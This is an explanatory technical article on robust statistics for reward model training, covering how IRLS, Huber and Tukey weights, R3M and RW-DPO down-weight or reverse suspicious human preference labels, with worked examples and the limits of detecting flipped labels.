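# Iteratively reweighted least squares for down-weighting suspicious human preference labels in reward model training

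## What are preference labels, and what does iteratively reweighted least squares do?

A preference label records which of two answers a person liked better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score that can be used to train a chatbot. Some labels are bad because annotators make mistakes, guess or get tired, and a few lie. Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) comes from robust statistics, which deals with data that contain gross errors. It fits a model, gives less weight to the observations that the model predicts badly, and fits again, repeating until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians devised it for numerical measurements. It extends naturally to preference labels, since a trained reward model also predicts some labels badly, but no published study seems to have used the textbook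 procedure unchanged on a language-model reward model. Published experiments use closely related methods instead, and many of them train a language model directly, without a separate reward model.

### From comparisons to scores

Each data point is a comparison, consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer the annotator preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why such data work. The annotator usually sees the answers side by side and picks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A scale with an odd number of points allows a tie. Most reward-model training uses only which answer was preferred and ignores the strength of the preference. AI models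 now supply many labels too, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected labels carefully for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gathering about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale with no tie option. The team kept the three judgments that agreed best and discarded the comparison if those three lay more than two steps apart. They then averaged the three and excluded pairs that averaged to a tie from reward-model training. This is already a kind of robust procedure, but it checks each person's judgment against other people's judgments of the same pair, which a project that pays for only one judgment per pair cannot do. IRLS checks the judgment against a model's prediction instead.

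A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To learn scores from comparisons it needs an assumption that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and the formula becomes

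P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

The margin of a comparison is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other one. Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average of

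loss = −log σ(margin).

With a margin of 2, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. With a margin of 0, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With a margin of −2, where the model contradicts the label, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Below that, the loss grows by roughly one for each further unit. The comparisons that the model contradicts therefore contribute most to the total loss, and training changes the scores most to fit them. The model learns new information from correct labels this way, but it also learns errors from wrong ones.

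Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss without training a separate reward model. An answer's implicit score is a constant times log(p/p_ref), where p is the answer's probability under the language model being trained and p_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy. Lowering −log σ(margin) therefore changes the language model directly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as "logistic regression on reward differences", so methods for robust regression can at least be applied to it. The book also cautions that the Bradley–Terry model behind this formula is useful because it gives a simple loss, but does not capture every source of variation in what people prefer.

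### How labels go wrong

The ordinary reward-model loss treats every label as true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about standard DPO, and it applies equally here. According to the guide, most real annotation data has between 5% and 20% of its labels flipped, meaning that they report the reverse of the true preference.

The simplest kind of bad label is a slip, where the annotator prefers A but clicks B. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice a similar mismatch. Fifty participants chose between two AI answers and then had to justify each choice. On four trials per participant, the justification page showed the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and some wrote confident reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. The swap was hard to spot because the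 page no longer showed the two answers side by side, but annotators using a similar page to review their labels would presumably miss most real slips too.

A guess is different, because the person has no settled preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists fatigue, subjectivity and ambiguous tasks among the causes of annotation error, and any of these can leave a person choosing more or less at random. Repeating the question gives some idea of how often this happens. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it only "slightly better". The sample is small, but they were judging answers to their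 own past questions, which should be about as favourable a setting as any.

Forced choices on ties make up another group. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of annotations are ties in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons whose annotators could declare a tie. Without that option, the same people would have to pick a side, perhaps at random or out of a habit such as favouring the longer answer.

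Other labels are hostile and come from people or bots who want to distort the result. Arena is a public website where visitors vote between answers from different models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) worked with 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as the work of bots or adversaries, which excludes any that Arena missed.

These kinds of error differ in how many flipped labels they give a weighting scheme to detect. A slip always reverses the true preference, and a hostile label usually does. A guess between answers of unequal quality reverses it about half the time and is otherwise correct. A forced choice on a tie cannot be a flip, because there is no true preference to reverse.

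### Least squares with weights that change

Least squares fits a model by minimizing the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between an observation and the model's prediction. If the model is a single number that represents a whole batch of measurements, the least-squares answer is their mean. Because the residuals are squared, an observation twice as far from the prediction adds four times as much to the sum, so one extreme value can change the fit a lot.

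Weighted least squares multiplies each squared residual by a weight and minimises Σ w·r². For the single-number model this gives the weighted mean, Σ w·y / Σ w. Someone who knew which observations were bad could give them a weight of zero and stop there. Without that knowledge the weights have to come from the residuals, and this creates a circle, because the residuals depend on the fit and the fit depends on the weights. IRLS goes round the circle until it settles. The steps, as Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, set them out, are these:

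1. Fit the model, for example by ordinary least squares.
2. Compute the residuals and turn each one into a weight, with smaller weights for larger residuals.
3. Refit by weighted least squares with those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

UCLA's *Robust Regression* describes the result as a compromise between throwing doubtful points out and treating all points alike.

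The weights are less arbitrary than they may look. They come from a family of estimators that the Swiss statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964 under the name M-estimators (the M is for maximum likelihood). An M-estimator picks the fit that minimises Σ ρ(r), where ρ is a loss function that equals zero at r = 0 and never falls as the residual grows in either direction. Least squares is the special case ρ(r) = ½r². To find the minimum, differentiate and set the result to zero. With ψ for the derivative of ρ, and x for the features of an observation, this gives

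Σ ψ(r)·x = 0.

If we define w(r) = ψ(r)/r, the equation becomes Σ w(r)·r·x = 0, which is the condition that a weighted least-squares fit satisfies. For ordinary least squares, every weight is 1.

Two weight functions dominate in practice. Both start by dividing the residual by a typical residual size s, so that u = r/s. Huber's weights are

w(u) = 1 if |u| ≤ k, and k/|u| if |u| > k,

and the bisquare weights of the American statistician John Tukey are

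w(u) = (1 − (u/c)²)² if |u| ≤ c, and 0 if |u| > c.

Huber's capped weights shrink beyond the threshold k just fast enough to keep weight times residual constant, so a very extreme observation has no more influence on the fit than a moderately extreme one, but it never drops out. Tukey's redescending weights begin to fall as soon as the residual leaves zero and reach zero at c, where the observation does drop out. The customary constants are k = 1.345 and c = 4.685. Fox and Weisberg note that with either of them the estimator keeps 95% efficiency when the errors are normal, so on clean data it loses about as much precision as it would if one observation in twenty were thrown away.

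The typical residual size s is usually estimated with a robust scale, the median of the absolute residuals divided by 0.6745. A few extreme values hardly affect the median, but they can inflate the standard deviation enough to make their own residuals look ordinary. Dividing by 0.6745 makes the estimate agree with the standard deviation when the errors are normal.

The bisquare comes from a 1974 paper on fitting polynomials to spectroscopic data, in which Albert Beaton and Tukey also used repeated reweighting to compute the fit. Holland and Welsch (1977) reviewed ways of computing robust regressions in *Robust Regression Using Iteratively Reweighted Least-Squares*, concentrating on IRLS. They had also written a subroutine library, ROSEPACK, with Virginia Klema, and included their weight functions so that other people could run the method without programming it from scratch.

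### Five scores by hand

Suppose the same thing has five scores: 4.8, 5.0, 5.1, 5.3 and 9.8. Their mean is 6.0, which is higher than four of the five. The median is 5.1, and the absolute distances from it are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 4.7. The median of those distances is 0.2, so the robust scale is 0.2/0.6745, or about 0.30, which we keep fixed from here on to shorten the arithmetic. Huber's threshold in the units of the scores is then 1.345 × 0.30, or about 0.40. Any score within 0.40 of the current estimate gets full weight, and any score further away gets a weight of 0.40 divided by its distance from the estimate.

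The score of 9.8 is 3.8 away from the starting estimate of 6.0, so it gets a weight of 0.10. The sound scores also lose weight, because the outlier has pulled the mean away from all of them. The weighted mean is about 5.35, and the next iteration starts from that estimate.

| Estimate before | Weight of 4.8 | Weight of 5.0 | Weight of 5.1 | Weight of 5.3 | Weight of 9.8 | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
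| 6.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 5.35 |
| 5.35 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 5.18 |
| 5.18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 5.15 |

After three passes the estimate has settled near 5.15. The four sound scores are back at full weight, and their own mean is 5.05, so the outlier still shifts the estimate by 0.10. The cap limits the outlier's influence to that of a score 0.40 above the estimate, so the loop would still have ended at 5.15 if someone had typed 98 instead of 9.8 by mistake. Bisquare weights, started from the same mean, remove the outlier completely and settle at about 5.05.

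The choice of scale matters a good deal even here. If the ordinary standard deviation of the five scores, 2.13, replaces 0.30 as the scale, Huber's threshold rises to 2.87, the outlier keeps most of its weight, and the loop stops near 5.77.

### Choosing weights is choosing a loss

Although every refit changes the weights, the loop settles because each pass either lowers the robust loss Σ ρ(r) or leaves it unchanged. For an observation whose current residual is a, with Huber's or Tukey's loss, there is always a parabola that touches the curve ρ at a and lies on or above it everywhere else. The steepness of this parabola is the weight w(a). Adding up the parabolas for all observations gives the weighted least-squares problem that step 3 solves. This sum equals the robust loss at the old estimate and is no larger at the new one. Since the robust loss is never greater than the sum, it cannot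 have risen.

Statisticians call this majorization–minimization. In *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems*, Mukhoty, Gopakumar and colleagues (2020) analyse the case of weights of 1/|r| with an upper limit. They find that the loop then minimises a rescaled Huber loss, though they suspect that others already knew this. In the five-score example, the total Huber loss drops from 2.63 at the mean to 1.93 after one pass and 1.86 after two, then barely changes.

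The loop can lower the loss at every step and still converge to a wrong estimate. Huber's loss has a single minimum, so with a fixed scale the loop reaches it from any starting point. The bisquare loss can have several minima, as Breheny cautions in lecture notes on the algorithm. If the bisquare loop starts at 9.8 instead of 6.0, every other score lies beyond the cutoff, gets a weight of zero, and stays there. The loop then returns 9.8 as the answer and treats the four sound scores as outliers. Several bad observations that agree with one another can have a similar effect even from an ordinary starting point. They pull the first fit towards themselves until their residuals look small, which statisticians call masking.

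Choosing a rule w(r) for turning residuals into weights also determines a loss, the function whose derivative is w(r)·r. Huber's rule corresponds to a loss that grows quadratically near zero and linearly further out. Tukey's corresponds to a loss that is flat past a cutoff, so moving a prediction slightly closer to or further from the observation there doesn't change the loss. Applying Tukey's rule to preference data therefore means deciding in advance that a label stops counting as evidence of what people want once the model gives it a low enough probability.

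Comparisons are easy to weight mechanically, by multiplying each one's −log σ(margin) by a weight and minimising the sum. Driss and colleagues train reward models on this kind of weighted loss, although they learn the weights from a small trusted dataset instead of deriving them from residuals. The reason for trusting the weights is harder to carry over. In the five-score example, 9.8 is clearly odd because the other four scores lie within half a point of one another and it is more than fifteen scale units away. A comparison has no such distance, because its label only records which of two answers was preferred, and its residual, 1 − σ(margin), always lies between 0 and 1.

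Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest labels go against the scores fairly often. If one answer's true score is higher by 1, the model predicts that 27% of judgments will favour the other answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 300,000 labels were drawn from a model of this kind. Of these, 33.6% differed from the label that the scores alone would give, although the simulation included no careless or malicious labelling. Real annotators add further disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, on which two reasonable people may differ. A large residual may therefore come from a bad label, but it may equally come from an honest minority view, or from a reward model that has not yet learned what the annotator saw.

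## How is a residual turned into a weight when the data are pairwise choices?

A comparison's residual stays between 0 and 1, so it has no obvious cutoff for outliers, and a weighting rule has to specify how much a label counts when the model gives it a probability of 30% or 2%. Two recent methods for preference data do this explicitly. R3M (2024) caps every label's influence at the same maximum. RW-DPO (2026) counts a label less the lower the probability the model gives it, and can end up reversing the label. Both take their main ideas from robust logistic regression, which statisticians have worked on since the early 1980s.

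### Two procedures called IRLS

Statistical software routinely fits logistic models by IRLS, even when the goal is not robustness to bad labels. No formula gives the best-fitting coefficients directly, so the software approximates the loss near the current estimate by a weighted sum of squares, minimises that sum, and repeats. Each observation has weight p(1 − p), where p = σ(margin) is the probability that the current fit assigns to the recorded label.

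This weight does not depend on whether the label agrees with the model. It is 0.018 at margins of both +4 and −4, because p and 1 − p swap values. A low weight means only that the model is confident about which response is preferred. A label that contradicts the model keeps its full influence because the software also replaces each label with an adjusted target, margin + 1/p. The target is 5.0 when the margin is +4 and 51.6 when it is −4. Multiplying the weight by the distance from the margin to the target gives the ordinary residual, 1 − p, which is 0.018 for the label that agrees with the model and 0.98 for the one that does not.

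*Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Green, 1984) covers both uses of the name, the computational method and, separately, "some robust and resistant alternatives". For a logistic model, "was fitted by IRLS" is best read as the computational method unless the author says otherwise.

A robust logistic fit adds a second layer of weights. Cantoni and Ronchetti proposed a well-known version in 2001, and *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018) gives it as a single equation that shows both layers. The equation standardises the residual by dividing it by the square root of p(1 − p), the variance of the label. Huber's function then caps its magnitude at 1.35. For a pairwise comparison, the standardised residual is e^(−margin/2), which is 0.14 at a margin of +4 and 7.4 at −4, so Huber's weights are 1 and 0.18. The equation also subtracts a correction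 term, which matters a great deal for preference labels.

### The pull of one label

To see what a weight acts on, it helps to work out how much a single comparison moves the reward model. The last layer of a reward model takes the numbers that the language model has computed for an answer, its features, multiplies each by a coefficient and adds them up to get the score. When training lowers −log σ(margin), one comparison changes these coefficients in proportion to

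σ(−margin) × (features of the answer labelled better − features of the other answer).

Each comparison's contribution to the log-likelihood gradient is the residual, 1 − σ(margin), multiplied by a term that doesn't depend on how well the label fits. Training stops when these contributions sum to zero, which is the same kind of condition as Σ ψ(r)·x = 0 in robust regression. A robust weight multiplies each comparison's contribution.

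The label's part of the pull never exceeds 1. Ordinary reward-model training therefore resembles Huber's method in one respect, since a label the model rates as nearly impossible has hardly more influence than one it rates as very unlikely. The feature part, however, has no upper limit. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the product above is exact for the last layer and derives an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network. It also reports that, among comparisons with nearly equal residuals, the size of the gradient still rose with the distance between the two answers' features.

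The effect differs by subject. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs of answers to reasoning questions lie closest together and get the weakest updates. The model's features for a correct program and one with a single fatal mistake can be almost the same, while those for a refusal and a harmful answer are very different. Xie and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each comparison's loss by the average feature distance divided by its own distance, and report gains of over 5% on the benchmark's reasoning category. This weight does not depend on the residual and would strengthen a wrong label on two nearly identical answers, so it cannot replace a robust weight.

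A weight based on residuals may do little about a comparison with extreme features, which has high leverage. Wang (2020), in *Unified Robust Estimation*, shows this in a simulated linear regression with 100 observations. With 10% of the responses corrupted, Huber's method had a prediction error of 0.55, compared with 2.44 for least squares and 0.50 for the true coefficients. When the corrupted observations also had extreme features, the error was 3.45 for Huber's method and 3.43 for least squares. Tukey's bisquare had an error of 0.51 in both cases.

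Robust logistic regression has dealt with leverage by adding weights that depend on the features. According to Wang, Green (1984) and Carroll and Pederson (1993) used weights based on how badly the model fits the label and weights based on the features. *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models* (2019) describes a weighted estimator that Croux and Haesbroeck proposed in 2003 to bound the influence of any one observation. Neither R3M nor RW-DPO includes a feature weight.

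### Capping the pull with R3M

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) allows for bad labels by giving each comparison its own unknown shift δ. The probability of the recorded label becomes σ(margin + δ). A sound label has δ = 0. A large positive δ makes a label that contradicts the model's scores probable without changing the scores.

If shifts were free, every label could be explained by one, and the reward model would learn nothing. R3M therefore charges for them. For each comparison it minimises

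−log σ(margin + δ) + λ|δ|,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With the scores held fixed, increasing δ is worthwhile as long as it lowers the first term faster than it raises the second. The two rates are equal when σ(−margin − δ) = λ, which gives

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − margin, 0}.

Training alternates between computing δ with this formula and taking an ordinary gradient step on the reward model with δ held fixed. The formula takes almost no compute.

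Although Bukharin and colleagues present R3M as a model with shifts, it contains a hidden weight. Whenever δ is above zero, the label's part of the pull is exactly λ. It would otherwise have been σ(−margin). R3M therefore trains as if each comparison had the weight

min(1, λ/σ(−margin)).

With λ = 0.3, shifts begin at a margin of log(1/0.3 − 1), or about 0.85:

| Margin | Shift δ | Label's pull without shift | Label's pull with shift | Implied weight |
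|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.85 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 1.85 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The worst contradiction still contributes exactly as large a gradient as a mild one, and the weight never falls below λ, however improbable the label. With any λ under one half, R3M also down-weights labels that the model weakly agrees with, like the one at a margin of 0.5. Its main effect is to narrow the gap between contradicted labels and the rest. The gradient from the label at −4 is about 21 times as large as that from the label at 3 before the cap, and about 6 times as large with it.

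These are capped weights in Huber's sense, and in linear regression the match is exact. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, gave each observation its own shift, penalized in proportion to its size, and proved that the fitted coefficients are the same as Huber's. Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, applied the same method to logistic regression with a single source of noisy labels. In a simulation with 500 training examples, flipping 30% of the labels in one class reduced the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression from 96.6% to 80.4%. The version with shifts reached 84.2%, and it matched ordinary logistic regression on clean labels.

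Tibshirani also tried it on gene-expression data from 62 colon tissues, nine of which biologists suspected were mislabeled. Seven tissues got a nonzero shift, all among those nine, and each shift was in the right direction. This is encouraging for flags based on shifts, but nine suspects in one small dataset are weak evidence about how such flags would perform on tens of thousands of preference labels.

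Bukharin and colleagues trained separate reward models with R3M only for simulated robots, using small networks. For language models, they added the shifts to DPO. R3M beat ordinary training in nearly all the robot tests, and its DPO version beat plain DPO on dialogue and summarisation.

They also prove a theorem about how accurately the method recovers the true scores. It assumes a finite set of prompts and answers, and shifts that are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, so an adversary may choose them. With n comparisons, s of them corrupted, the squared error in the scores is at most a constant times

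s/n + (number of prompts × number of possible answers)/n.

The second term is the usual error from estimating that many scores, and it vanishes as data accumulate. The first term vanishes only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If one label in ten is bad at every dataset size, s/n stays at 0.1 and the bound never reaches zero. Real annotation probably works like that, since additional annotators of the same kind make mistakes at the same rate.

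The theorem has another problem. It sets λ = 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons, which is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula for a single comparison. That formula makes every shift zero when λ = 1. Taken literally, the bound therefore applies to ordinary training without robust weights, and it can't explain why a smaller λ should do better.

### Letting the weight fall further

R3M's penalty rises steadily with the size of the shift, so the method never completely discounts a label that strongly contradicts the reward model. She and Owen found that this kind of penalty fails on standard test cases for outlier detection. One is an artificial dataset of 75 observations, in which the first ten are outliers with high leverage and the next four are sound but also have unusual features. With this penalty, their procedure flagged the four sound observations and none of the ten outliers. It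 flagged exactly the ten outliers when they switched to a rule that sets the shift to zero for small residuals and to the full residual for large ones. The penalty corresponding to that rule stops increasing once the shift is large enough.

Wang's general recipe for such weights comes closest to textbook IRLS for comparisons. Wang passes each observation's ordinary logistic loss through a function g that rises ever more slowly, then weights the observation by g′(loss), the slope of g at the current loss. The loop runs as in linear regression, with a weighted logistic fit in place of weighted least squares. It never raises the total of g(loss), by the same argument as before, except that a straight line touching g from above replaces the parabola. Wang credits Pregibon (1982) with the idea of applying a Huber-type g to the logistic loss.

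A g that goes flat above some loss, like Tukey's, discards every comparison beyond that point. A smoother choice is g = 1 − e^(−loss). Its slope is e^(−loss), which for a comparison equals σ(margin), the probability the model gives the label. A label at a margin of −4 would keep 2% of its weight, and one at −1 would keep 27%. Wang tested the recipe on regression and classification data but not on preferences between answers from a language model.

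### Trusting, ignoring and reversing with RW-DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go one step further and let the weight pass through zero influence to the other side. Each comparison has a reliability w between 0 and 1, the probability that the annotation reports the true preference and not its reverse. The probability of the recorded label is

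w·σ(margin) + (1 − w)·σ(−margin).

When the reliability w is 1, this is the ordinary model. When w is ½, the probability is one half whatever the margin, so the comparison has no effect on training, whereas an ordinary weight of ½ would keep half of its effect. When w is 0, the method treats the label as reversed and trains on the opposite preference.

With a separate unknown reliability w for each comparison, the model could explain any set of labels, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for lowering w. The penalty depends on −log w. It is zero at w = 1, rises steeply at first as w falls, and levels off once w reaches a chosen saturation value, w_sat. Lowering w further adds no penalty, so even treating a label as fully reversed carries a finite penalty. When the model favors the same response as the label, lowering w would add a penalty and make the label less probable, so w stays at exactly 1. When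 the model favors the other response, lowering w makes the label more probable, and the method lowers it as long as the gain exceeds the penalty.

One pass goes as follows:

1. Compute all margins under the current model and divide them by their robust scale. Call the result z.
2. Keep w = 1 for every comparison with z ≥ 0.
3. For the others, set w to the smaller of 1 and [q/(1 + q)] / (1 − e^(−|z|)), where q is the current slope of the charge.
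4. Train the language model for a while with these reliabilities, using the original margins, and start again.

The slope q starts at e^c − 1, where c is a constant called the cut. The formula for the first pass then simplifies to (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|)), which is below 1 exactly when z is below −c. The method therefore starts to down-weight a label once the model's prediction disagrees with it by more than c robust scale units.

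For their language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues chose c = 0.85 and w_sat = 0.005. With these settings, a standardised margin of −1 gives a first-pass reliability of 0.91, and −4 gives 0.58. Repeating the update at the same margins lowers these only slightly, to about 0.90 and 0.55, because the slope of the penalty barely changes. No label's reliability can fall below 0.54, so the language-model runs never reversed a label.

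Reversal needs a higher saturation value. With c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, the reliability of a comparison whose standardised margin stays at −4 falls through 0.64, 0.53, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.26. Once it is below 0.3, lowering it further adds no penalty, so the next update sets it to zero. The reliability of a comparison at −1.5 instead settles at about 0.71. The threshold between these two outcomes is a margin of −1.87.

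RW-DPO standardises the margins because they grow during training. Without this step, the same rule would flag a larger and larger share of the data as the model became more confident, and the reweighting would make the margins grow further. PLC-DPO, another method that corrects labels according to their margins, standardises them for the same reason. In the five-score example, the robust scale measured the typical error of sound observations, but here it also reflects how much the answers differ in quality. In a dataset full of clearly unequal pairs, the scale is large and the model has to contradict a label more strongly before RW-DPO flags it.

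Luo and colleagues compare their procedure to IRLS with a median-based scale. Both alternate between fitting and weighting, but in practice Luo and colleagues simplify the loop to fit into normal training. The first 43 of 621 updates are plain DPO. After that, they recompute reliabilities for each small batch, with a scale taken from the 2,000 most recent margins. All of their language-model results are for DPO, where the win rate held up as they flipped more labels. They did not train a separate reward model, but the formulas need only a margin, so they could also be applied to one.

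### How the rules compare

How much influence a label retains depends on its original margin as well as its reliability w, because a likelihood that allows for errors discounts improbable labels. J. B. Copas proposed such a likelihood for logistic regression in 1988, with one flip rate ε for all observations. It is RW-DPO's model with every reliability equal to 1 − ε. Even with one shared flip rate, the discount differs between comparisons, because a label that would be very improbable if correct is more likely to be a flip. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) plots the weight function implied by a constant mislabelling rate alongside one that needs no such rate.

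The table gives the label's contribution to the pull towards the recorded preference under each rule discussed so far. The RW-DPO entries use a robust scale of 1, which makes the original and standardised margins equal.

| Rule | Margin −4 | Margin −1 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| R3M, λ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Copas, 10% flips | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
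| Weight equal to σ(margin) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| RW-DPO, c = 0.85, first pass | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| RW-DPO, c = 1, w_sat = 0.3, settled | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Capping is the only approach in the table that leaves a strongly contradicted label with much influence. This is a serious weakness if such labels are mostly errors, but an advantage if they are mostly cases the model has yet to learn. The other rules remove almost all of the label's influence at −4. This includes RW-DPO at a reliability of 0.58, even though that sounds like a mild discount. With a larger robust scale, the original margins would also be larger and the label would lose even more influence. With original margins close to zero, it would keep about a sixth of its influence.

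Reversing a label that the model strongly contradicts has little more effect than discarding it. The reversed label has a margin of +4, so the model already agrees with it and learns almost nothing more from it, hence the −0.02. Reversal matters more for labels that the model contradicts only moderately, where it is also more likely to be a mistake. Wrongly reversing a label is worse than wrongly discarding it, because it adds false information as well as losing a correct label. Luo and colleagues give a similar reason for not reversing labels in their language-model runs, where at most half of the labels they flagged were really flips.

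### Why discounting contradictions exaggerates the scores

All of these rules have a drawback even when every annotator is honest. In the earlier example, the true scores of two answers differ by 1, so 73% of annotators prefer the better answer and 27% prefer the other. Ordinary training converges where the gradients from the two groups cancel. This happens at an estimated difference of 1, where each majority label contributes a gradient of size 0.27 and each minority label one of size 0.73, so the two groups' totals are equal (0.73 × 0.27 = 0.27 × 0.73).

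R3M with λ = 0.3 caps the pull of each minority label at 0.30. The two sides now balance only when a majority label's pull has fallen to 0.11, which happens at an estimated difference of 2.09. The model's estimate is that 89% of people prefer the better answer, when the true figure is 73%. Copas's likelihood with an assumed flip rate of 10% would give a difference of 1.32. With weights equal to σ(margin), the minority's pull is too weak to balance the majority's at any difference, so the estimate grows without limit.

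Statisticians remove this bias with correction terms like the one in Cantoni and Ronchetti's equation. Bianco and Yohai published a corrected version of Pregibon's method in 1996. The terms are often hard to compute, as *Just Identified Indirect Inference Estimator* (2022) notes, but without them the estimates are inconsistent, meaning they don't converge to the true values as more data is added.

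The correction has an awkward consequence for preference labels, because a fully corrected method must give the same weight to a label that agrees with the model and one that contradicts it. Let a and b be the weights of the agreeing and contradicting labels for the same pair of answers. If the model is right and gives the agreeing label a probability of p, the average pulls on the two sides are p·a·(1 − p) and (1 − p)·b·p. Since a label has only two possible values, these pulls must cancel each other, which happens only if a = b. In Cantoni and Ronchetti's method, the uncorrected weights of 1 and 0.18 at margins of +4 and −4 both become 0.20 after the correction. The method then discounts comparisons on which the model is confident, whichever answer the annotator chose.

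Discounting labels because they contradict the model therefore introduces some bias under the Bradley–Terry model. This can still be worthwhile if enough of the contradicting labels are flips, since flips also bias the scores, by pulling them too close together. Whether the bias is acceptable also depends on how the scores are used. Wang proves that, under mild conditions, losses of this family still identify the more probable of two outcomes, although they give the wrong probability for it. A reward model trained with such a loss would then rank two answers correctly but get the difference between their scores wrong. Similarly, the guarantees that Luo and colleagues prove for RW-DPO in a simplified linear model cover the direction of the preferences but not their strength.

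In one of Wang's datasets, a hospital in the United Kingdom asked 135 expectant mothers whether they would try to breastfeed. An ordinary logistic regression gave some of them a probability of at least 80% for one decision, but they made the other. Eight of these women received the smallest robust weights. The weighted fit estimated a stronger effect of smoking on the decision than the ordinary fit did, as expected from the arithmetic above. Wang reports no evidence that the eight decisions were recorded wrongly.

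## Does a large residual mean that a label is wrong?

A large residual is weak evidence of a bad label unless the two answers differ a lot in quality. On pairs of similar quality, which seem to make up much of real preference data, most labels that contradict the scores are probably sound. Pooling one annotator's residuals over many comparisons gives far stronger evidence, but it identifies unusual annotators, some of whom are sincere people with minority tastes.

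### What one label can reveal

In the easiest case, we know the true scores, so the reward model adds no errors. Let d be the size of the true difference in score between two answers. An annotator compares the answers honestly, and we then toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the label. The task is to tell from the final label whether it was reversed.

The best rule is to call the label a flip whenever it favours the worse answer. This rule wrongly flags the labels of honest annotators who prefer the worse answer. It also misses the flip when the coin toss reverses such a label, because the label then favours the better answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rule errs with probability 1/(1 + e^d) whether or not the label was flipped, so that is also its overall error rate. Luo and colleagues prove that no rule based on a single label can do better.

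| True score difference d | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 2% |

In practice the error will be higher, because a real reward model has to estimate the scores, partly from the very labels under test.

For large d the rule's error rate is close to e^(−d), so it makes about n·e^(−d) mistakes among n comparisons, and this number drops below one only when d exceeds log n. Luo and colleagues prove that if every comparison has a d of at least (1 + ε) log n, for some fixed ε above zero, the expected number of mistakes shrinks towards zero as n grows and the rule finds every flip with near certainty. But if d stays below some constant for a fixed share of the comparisons, each of those keeps a fixed chance of error, and the probability of getting them all right tends to zero whatever the method. For 40,000 comparisons, log n is 10.6. At that difference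 only about one honest annotator in 40,000 would choose the worse answer, so a developer would have little need to pay people to compare such a pair.

Reweighting can help without catching every flip, so falling short of log n doesn't make it useless, but it does limit what the theory behind RW-DPO can guarantee. Luo and colleagues also prove that their method flags the right comparisons, apart from a vanishing share, even when a fixed fraction of labels is flipped. That proof assumes that score differences grow faster than log n as the dataset grows, so that nearly all honest choices become close to certain. This assumption is unrealistic because real annotators don't become more decisive as more labels are collected.

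### Most contradictions can be honest

The coin toss was also generous in another way, because it made half of all labels flips. If the flip rate is ε, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a label favouring the worse answer is a flip:

odds = ε/(1 − ε) × e^d.

In 1,000 comparisons with d = 2 and a flip rate of 10%, 88 of the 100 flipped labels favour the worse answer, as do 107 of the 900 sound labels. A label that favours the worse answer therefore has only a 45% chance of being a flip, even though the model gave that label a probability of 12%. The other 12 flips favour the better answer, so their residuals don't look suspicious. At d = 4, the same calculation gives 98 flips and 16 sound labels that favour the worse answer, which raises the chance of a flip to 86%.

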